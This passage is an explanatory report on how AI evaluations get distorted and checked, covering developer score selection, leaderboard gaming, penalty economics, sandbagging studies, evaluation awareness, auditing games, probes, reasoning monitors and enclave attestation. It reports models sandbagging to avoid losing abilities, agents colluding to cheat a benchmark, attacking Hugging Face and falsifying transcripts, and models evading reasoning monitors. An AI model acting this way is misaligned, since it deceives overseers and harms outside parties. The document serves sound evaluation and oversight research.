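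No AI developer is publicly known to have deliberately fooled a dangerous-capability test in this way, but Volkswagen did something similar with emissions tests. From 2009 to 2015 it sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

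Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A more accurate laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only when regulators would not approve the next year's models.

The equivalent check for AI is to compare the official score with the model's performance on new questions, asked through the same service that customers use. The developer would have to explain a large gap, though the gap would not prove intent. A serious limitation is that outsiders usually can't test a model until it is released, and some models never are, whereas the researchers in West Virginia needed only a car.

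### Picking the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of one of them, Maverick, took second place on a leaderboard, but it was not the version Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd, according to Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a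 little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard had let some companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

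Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but the effect follows from simple statistics. The identical copies had error margins of about 21 points each. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good entries would beat their average by about 22 points through luck alone. The study's simulations give larger gains because the simulated variants also differ in quality, but the reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

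Arena has since changed some of its rules. The April 2026 version, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that enters a model before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ. A score from private testing is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. But companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw them.

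LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the selection bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. New votes do remove the part due to luck, because a variant's early luck won't persist. But they don't remove the advantage of a variant that won because it suits the tastes of Arena's voters without being more useful elsewhere, since the new votes come from people with the same tastes.

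A developer could use the same method to get a lower score on a safety test. In the earlier safety-margin example, a single test with a 5-point margin misses the dangerous model 31% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the miss rate rises to 84%.

A developer can also select the score by choosing how to analyze the results. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tasks. METR's standard method counts those attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer with a 24-hour threshold could have published only the 11-hour figure.

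Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. For a dangerous-capability test, the developer could register the model version, the number of runs and the method of analysis with an outside body before testing starts, and report every run to it afterwards. Some details might have to stay confidential, but disclosing the number of runs is unlikely to help anyone misuse the model.

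### The pressure to stay below the threshold

A team can reach a convenient score without anyone lying. It might make twenty small judgement calls, each of them defensible, and settle every close one in the direction that favors that score.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, has described this pressure. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if a model reached high thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. One threshold concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, and another concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years.

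*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cross a threshold. Its author thought that declaring a model over the threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in one developer pausing. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

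Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and was defending it, so he had a reason to emphasise the old version's faults. Still, his admission that the company had a strong motive to underrate its own models is more credible because it reflects badly on his employer.

Anthropic responded by separating the description of risk from the penalty. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the implied promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which are meant to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and a Roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky argues that staff will find it easier to write honestly when a bad conclusion does not stop the company's work. METR (2026) has already reviewed one report, on Claude Opus 4.6 and sabotage, although the policy required outside reviews only at a very high level of capability.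 Karnofsky concedes that the requirement would ideally start earlier.

Critics object to the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says these include a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the comments on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

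The change probably makes honest reports more likely, but it does so by reducing their consequences. Another solution would be to keep the consequences and let someone who would not be harmed by them make the determination. Anthropic's outside reviews are only a step in that direction.

### When honest reporting pays

Economists analyse this kind of problem as an inspection game. A company chooses whether to report honestly, and an inspector chooses whether to check. If the company gains *G* by under-reporting, faces a chance *p* of detection and would then pay a penalty *F*, honesty pays when

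*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a low score saves a developer $200 million in delayed sales and extra safeguards, and the chance of detection is 20%. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $200 million / 0.2, or $1 billion. This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if caught. If it would also lose the gain, a penalty above $800 million is enough.

The fines in current law are far below this. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators had reduced the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set much larger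 penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| SB 53 before the reduction | $10 million | $2 million |
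| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of computing | $100 million | $20 million |
| SB 1047, repeat violation, $1 billion of computing | $300 million | $60 million |
| Needed to offset a gain of $200 million | $1 billion | $200 million |

One false report might count as several violations of SB 53, since the law separately penalizes misleading statements, inadequate reports and failure to follow the company's own framework. But it would take about a thousand violations for the fines to reach $1 billion. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would deter only a developer that stood to gain less than that.

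SB 53 exempts a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it means the methods most easily explained as accidents, such as weak elicitation and short tests, are the hardest to punish.

Besides being fined, a developer caught cheating might lose customers, face lawsuits from people its model harmed, or have trouble hiring. For a company with $40 billion in yearly sales, losing 2.5% of one year's sales would cost $1 billion, so the damage to its reputation alone could be enough to deter it. But large penalties have little effect on people who think they have almost no chance of being caught. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, far more than it could plausibly have saved by cheating. The people responsible presumably did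 not expect anyone to find out.

Employees can considerably raise the chance that a misleading report is exposed. Suppose ten people know about the report and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 40%, and the penalty needed to deter a $200 million gain falls to $500 million. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to just under 10% and the necessary penalty rises to about $2.1 billion. In this example, protecting people who speak up can therefore deter as much as a roughly fourfold increase in the penalty.

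SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells METR about a bad test would have to look for protection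 elsewhere.

Companies can do more than the law requires. In March 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

The inspector's incentives also matter, as they do for people who challenge claims on an optimistic oracle. Suppose an inspection costs $5 million and always finds any under-reporting, and finding it is worth $50 million to the inspector. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of under-reporting is above 10%, so in equilibrium the developer under-reports 10% of the time, whatever the penalty. Doubling the penalty from $1 billion to $2 billion only reduces the share of reports inspected from 20% to 10%.

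A legal duty to inspect prevents the inspector from stopping when cheating seems rare. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers' compliance from 2028. Whether these audits deter under-reporting will depend on how often auditors can detect a weak test, since an auditor who checks only the paperwork may miss it.

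## How a model can distort its own score, and how testers check

A model can distort its own score even if the developer tests it carefully and reports everything. It may perform below its ability because somebody instructed or trained it to, or, without any such instruction, to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score. It may also cheat and score higher than its ability warrants.

Underperformance counts as sandbagging whether people trained the model to hide an ability or the model hides it for reasons of its own, but the cause affects the remedy. Audits and penalties can deter people from training a model this way. In the second case, penalties can't deter the model, and its developer may be as mistaken as everyone else about what the model can do.

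Sandbagging is also harder to allow for than weak elicitation. The earlier calculation of safety margins assumed that a test understates ability by a fixed amount. A model with information about the threshold could underperform by as much as it needed to stay below it, so a wider margin would only result in a lower score.

### Models that people tell or train to do worse

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues prompted two leading models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects. Their scores on these questions fell, while their general knowledge scores held up. The researchers also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and to aim for a particular score. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) sums up the result as showing that a model, or the people who handle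 it, can shape evaluation scores arbitrarily.

Password-locked models have since become the standard test cases for research on detecting sandbagging. Anyone with the password can measure a model's real ability, so researchers can check whether a detection method gives the right answer.

Current models also sandbag on request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both underperformed on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, when OpenAI told them to. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. On a set of programming tasks, only Astra underperformed when told to.

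Refusals can also lower a score without anyone intending it. On 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. Many of the lost points were refusals, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which came to 90%. That is probably too high, since Astra would have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the better figure for a safety commitment.

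### Models that do worse for reasons of their own

In December 2024, Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which includes an arithmetic test. Before the test, the model read in a document that its developers would remove its mathematical ability if it did too well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the questions right under this condition, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to score high. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also did worse when a high score would have meant losing the ability.

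Apollo had written the document and given the models a goal that depended on mathematics, so the scenario came close to prompting them to sandbag. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged to keep its capabilities when they served a long-term goal, and that the goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. If the instructions tell a model to care only about one goal, it is hard to tell whether any sandbagging that follows comes from the model's own tendencies or from the tester's instructions.

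A model could also hold back on safety work rather than on a capability test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates the two cases. A model that hides a dangerous ability avoids restrictions on its release, while one that does poor work on a security review or on alignment research weakens the safeguards. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like.

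Evidence on whether models sabotage research is mixed. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

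None of these cases involves a released model hiding a dangerous ability in a real evaluation. That is only mildly reassuring, because testers would have trouble noticing if a model did this.

### Recognising a test

To sandbag only during evaluations, a model has to recognise them. Testers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The system card for Astra gives several such figures.

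| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
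| Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The real coding work behind that simulation | Several models | 0.76% |

Anthropic reports the same trend in Claude models, with significantly more of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, puts the increase from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview at about 30%. It attributes this increase more to extra refusals and their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

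A model that detects that it is being tested may simply try harder. The larger problem is that testers then can't easily tell what its good behaviour shows. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and found high rates of test awareness, so it did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

These percentages also miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down, so a falling rate could mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicions. Even written reasoning can be unclear. OpenAI found that after heavy training on capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about graders that researchers could not tell whether the models thought they were in an alignment test. A model can also correctly recognise such a test but misjudge what the grader wants, such as by concluding that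 it should obey every instruction when the right response is to refuse.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of models cheating on a test occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an academic benchmark for hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way.

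METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, looked for a way to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

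Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Most of their later effort went into getting around that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

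Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research on cheating, and because they tended to help other agents.

Agents have learned to falsify the records that testers rely on. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials of this trick. METR saw no sign that an agent had used it to hide something important, but could not rule this out.

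METR's own evidence has a related weakness. Three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and described the agents' behaviour too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

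If the cheating had worked, the benchmark would have credited agents with solving tasks that nobody can solve. But those agents had just broken into a real company, which required hacking skill that the benchmark did not measure. Scoring by flags alone would have counted them as failures before the cheating worked and as successes afterwards, and neither result would have reflected what they could do.

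OpenAI then built a test of whether its models would do something similar again. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the systems around them, which an honest agent should leave alone. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went after such targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs. (The launch page from OpenAI gives Sol's figure as 48%, also with none for Astra.)

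OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and it cautions that a test with two planted services and unusually hard tasks is weak evidence about other situations. A test by the UK AI Security Institute supports that caution. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by contributing malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

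Other developers have also become less confident. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The UK institute's auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how well people could catch a sandbagging model when they were looking for one. The UK institute organised it with Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

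The red team trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

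| Model | What it really was | First verdict | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on most kinds of task | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking tasks only | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Yew | Honest: a small model padded to look larger | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

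The blue team got one of the five models right at first and two later, slightly worse than random guessing would have done. After the first phase, it said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. The rules may have exaggerated the team's confidence, because it could win only by assigning sandbaggers at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

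Reading transcripts misled the testers most. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weak model, using that model's outputs, so its mistakes looked just like the weak model's. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. The testers suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. Small models do this, but the testers thought Yew was a larger model.

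Changing the prompt did not work much better. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task. In a practice game where the red team had made little effort to deceive, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model.

Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by giving them a multiple-choice test. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. They would score 10 or lower out of 100 less than once in a thousand tries, so a person who scores that badly must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

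*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested whether small language models avoid the right answers when told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options instead, which brings the score close to chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* checks for this position preference by shuffling the options, but acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could also imitate an honest pattern of answers.

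### Further training

The most successful check in the auditing games was to train the model on the task itself. The blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly, and then reran the whole test. This training should raise the score a lot if the model already had the ability, whereas a model that lacked it should learn little from one example.

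This worked on both sandbaggers. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, with the biggest gains on the tasks it had sandbagged most. Oak's score on hacking tasks rose by about 35 points, but only in an analysis after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train it on those tasks.

Some honest models improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which is why the blue team kept accusing it. In noughts and crosses, almost every model reached nearly 100% after training, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the moves in the example. Oak also gained more from training than it had been hiding, since its password raised its score by only 13 points. Training reliably recovered hidden ability, but a gain after training was less reliable as proof that a model had been hiding anything.

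Whether training reveals a hidden ability can depend heavily on the training task. Training Cedar on one kind of task usually revealed its ability on the others too, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities by training models to stop refusing harmful requests, but in these games that method recovered nothing and made most scores worse.

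### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that testers could expose a sandbagger by making small random changes to its weights. Damage normally makes a model worse. But if a model contains both an ability and some mechanism that suppresses it, the damage may disrupt the suppression first, and the score goes up. Testers repeat the test at many noise levels and calculate an improvement ratio:

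ξ = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A ratio of 2 means that noise doubled the score. Models that researchers had prompted to sandbag often reached about 2. The models trained to sandbag in the auditing games were much harder to expose. Their ratio averaged 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where they were hiding ability and 1.038 (spread 0.076) on tasks where they performed well.

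The difference is statistically significant but too small for testers to tell whether a model sandbagged any given task. If the ratios follow roughly normal distributions with those spreads, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Because the ratio uses the best of many noisy runs, luck also inflates it. Testers need many runs, which gets expensive when each task takes an agent hours.

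### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity might give it away even when its answers look innocent. The blue team used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it works. If *x* is the list of those numbers at one point in the text, a linear probe calculates

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from examples with known labels. In this case the examples were true statements by a character playing honest and false ones by a character playing dishonest. A high score suggests that the model is in something like its dishonest state.

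The probes worked well on Cedar. Their scores were high across many tasks and fell when the researchers supplied the password, which the blue team did not have. But the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, because it couldn't be sure what they were detecting and could see them responding to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak. The probes failed altogether on Oak. The rules also helped the blue team by forbidding the red team to train its models against such detectors, which earlier research had shown was possible.

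*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work in which probes varied from model to model and did not carry over well from one kind of deception to another. This poor transfer is a serious drawback because testers have to train a probe on deception they can stage and then use it on deception they have never seen.

After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that people can label. In Cedar and Oak, they found components linked to programming errors and hedging. But in the ordinary model that Cedar and Oak came from, a component linked to refusing unethical requests was strongly active during tests in which the model refused nothing. A tester who saw that in a suspect model could easily have concluded that it was distorting its score.

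### Reading the written reasoning

If a model has to think through a plan to sandbag, the plan may appear in its written reasoning, which made monitoring that reasoning one of the most promising checks. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP and avoid detection, a second model that read Sol's reasoning identified nearly 100% of the questions Sol had deliberately got wrong. For Astra, the figure was below 11%, and on the programming tasks the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

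Astra hid its sandbagging this well only when told to. Just mentioning the monitor made no noticeable difference. But in a different test, where OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, just mentioning the monitor made Astra write much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of the attacks.

A monitor that also sees a model's actions should do better, and in that test it caught every attack. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which reads both reasoning and actions, caught almost none of the sandbagging on WMDP by either model. On the programming tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and 2.1% when Astra was trying to evade it. At that lower rate, 100 sandbagged tasks would still produce about two warnings, which a busy reviewer might dismiss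 as false alarms. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The UK institute also estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol can solve only those that take a person under 4 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, however.

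Astra still can't conceal long reasoning. OpenAI gave it hard mathematics problems to solve secretly while it worked on software, and a monitor with full access detected this every time. Such a monitor would therefore probably detect a complicated scheme, but a model doesn't need one to get a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose.

A developer could also accidentally destroy this evidence. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts instead of changing its behaviour.

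METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. This rule is sensible but hard for outsiders to check, because a developer could break it without noticing, and the transcripts would then look cleaner. Testers who rely on written reasoning therefore need to know how the developer trained the model. Even that may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but it has not yet explained why Astra controls its reasoning so well.

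### What a clean result can show

A check that reveals a hidden ability settles the matter, but when a check finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or the check may have failed. Suppose testers see a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. They use a check that catches 60% of sandbaggers and never accuses an honest model. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

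A second check of the same quality would reduce it to under 2%, but only if the two checks did not fail on the same models. That assumption is doubtful, because Cedar fooled both the people who read its transcripts and those who changed its prompts.

Nobody really knows the 60% either. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a detector by building one sandbagging model and checking whether the detector can tell it from an honest one. A detector that passes has caught one method of sandbagging, which somebody may have designed without that detector in mind. Passing more tests like this can't establish how often the detector would catch a method nobody has thought of.

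The best response to possible sandbagging is to train every model to do its best on the dangerous task and use the score it gets afterwards. Testers then don't have to know whether a model is sandbagging. If some of the improvement is new learning, the score may overstate the original model's ability. That error leads to a false alarm rather than a missed danger, and an attacker with the weights could do the same training. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. In their tests, training on one example per task removed the sandbagging from both sandbagging models, which narrows the elicitation gap considerably for models like those.

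Models that sandbag for a purpose might resist training better than password-locked models, which only follow a trained habit. Such a model could perform well whenever it recognised training and sandbag elsewhere. It could also hide only the abilities that testers had not thought to train, as Oak did.

The method needs correct examples too, and for open-ended research there may be none. Testers can then try reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the good ones. That requires somebody to recognise a good attempt, and the model has to make one. If a sandbagger lets itself succeed only once in a million attempts, the chance of seeing even one success in 10,000 is

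1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

so training would almost certainly have nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking. A few correct examples at the start could break the pattern, provided that someone can write them. For the most dangerous biological tasks, that means finding an expert who can write a correct solution and is willing to, and then guarding both the solution and the model trained on it. An outside evaluator who can only send the model questions can't use the method at all.

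## Proving which test was run on which model

Most people who rely on a capability score never see the test. They get a number from a developer or evaluator and have to trust that someone ran the agreed test, unchanged, on the model the developer released. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick shows that this trust can be misplaced.

Verifying that the right test ran on the right model is a narrower problem than verifying that the score reflects the model's true ability, and it has better solutions. A computer can produce an attestation, which is a signed, checkable statement that a given program ran on given inputs. Some methods come from blockchain oracles, whose designers needed to show strangers where data came from.

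### Town Crier and DECO

Suppose a smart contract needs a share price from a website. The person who runs the oracle could invent one. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, doesn't prevent this, because the website and its visitor share secret keys during a visit. The visitor can be sure that a page is genuine, but could also use the keys to forge one, so a saved copy isn't proof to anyone else.

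Town Crier, a 2016 system, solves this by fetching the page inside a sealed area of a processor and signing it there with a key that the oracle's operator can't read. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) needs no special hardware. The visitor has to commit to the data it received before it has everything needed to forge a page. The visitor can then prove a fact about the page without revealing the rest, for example that the birth date in a payroll record makes someone over 18. The proofs for the paper's three applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

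Both systems prove where data came from but not that it is true, so a payroll record with the wrong birth date would still produce a valid proof. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone could quote a genuine extract out of context, so their system checks where on the page it appeared. Test scores can also mislead when taken out of context. In Anthropic's trial with novices, for example, the Claude Opus 4 group's average meant little without the control group's.

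### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

An outsider needs to know how a capability score was calculated as well as who sent it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show this using hashes and trusted execution environments.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one number in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

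A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can tell what is running inside. Each chip has a secret key from the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, it takes the fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the list. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can compile it and compare fingerprints. The person checking also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signed reply, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

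The following steps are close to Schnabl and colleagues' design, but both fingerprints come out before the test starts:

1. The evaluator fixes the questions, the marking program and the settings, and publishes their fingerprint.
2. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the model's weights.
3. Both sides check the enclave's signed list of software, then send it their files in encrypted form.
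4. The enclave takes the fingerprints of the files it received, runs the test, and signs a statement that links those fingerprints to the score.
5. The statement goes into a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
6. When customers use the model, another enclave compares its weights with the fingerprint in the log before it answers.

The last step concerns differences between the tested model and the released one. Outsiders could have used fingerprints to tell whether OpenAI's tested checkpoints were identical to the models it released. But fingerprints can't show how much a difference matters, because any change, trivial or dangerous, produces an entirely new fingerprint.

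The log also has to include abandoned runs, or a developer could repeat a test until it got a score it liked. Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off mid-run. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts and another with the result, so an unfinished run would be visible if the log kept both.

Their prototype was very slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used did not support graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The price per token was about 48 times as high. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for ordinary processors without an enclave.)

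The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Their design lets an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the compressed copy to the original, so nobody can substitute an unrelated model. But the copy may be less capable, and a safety test on it could miss a danger in the original.

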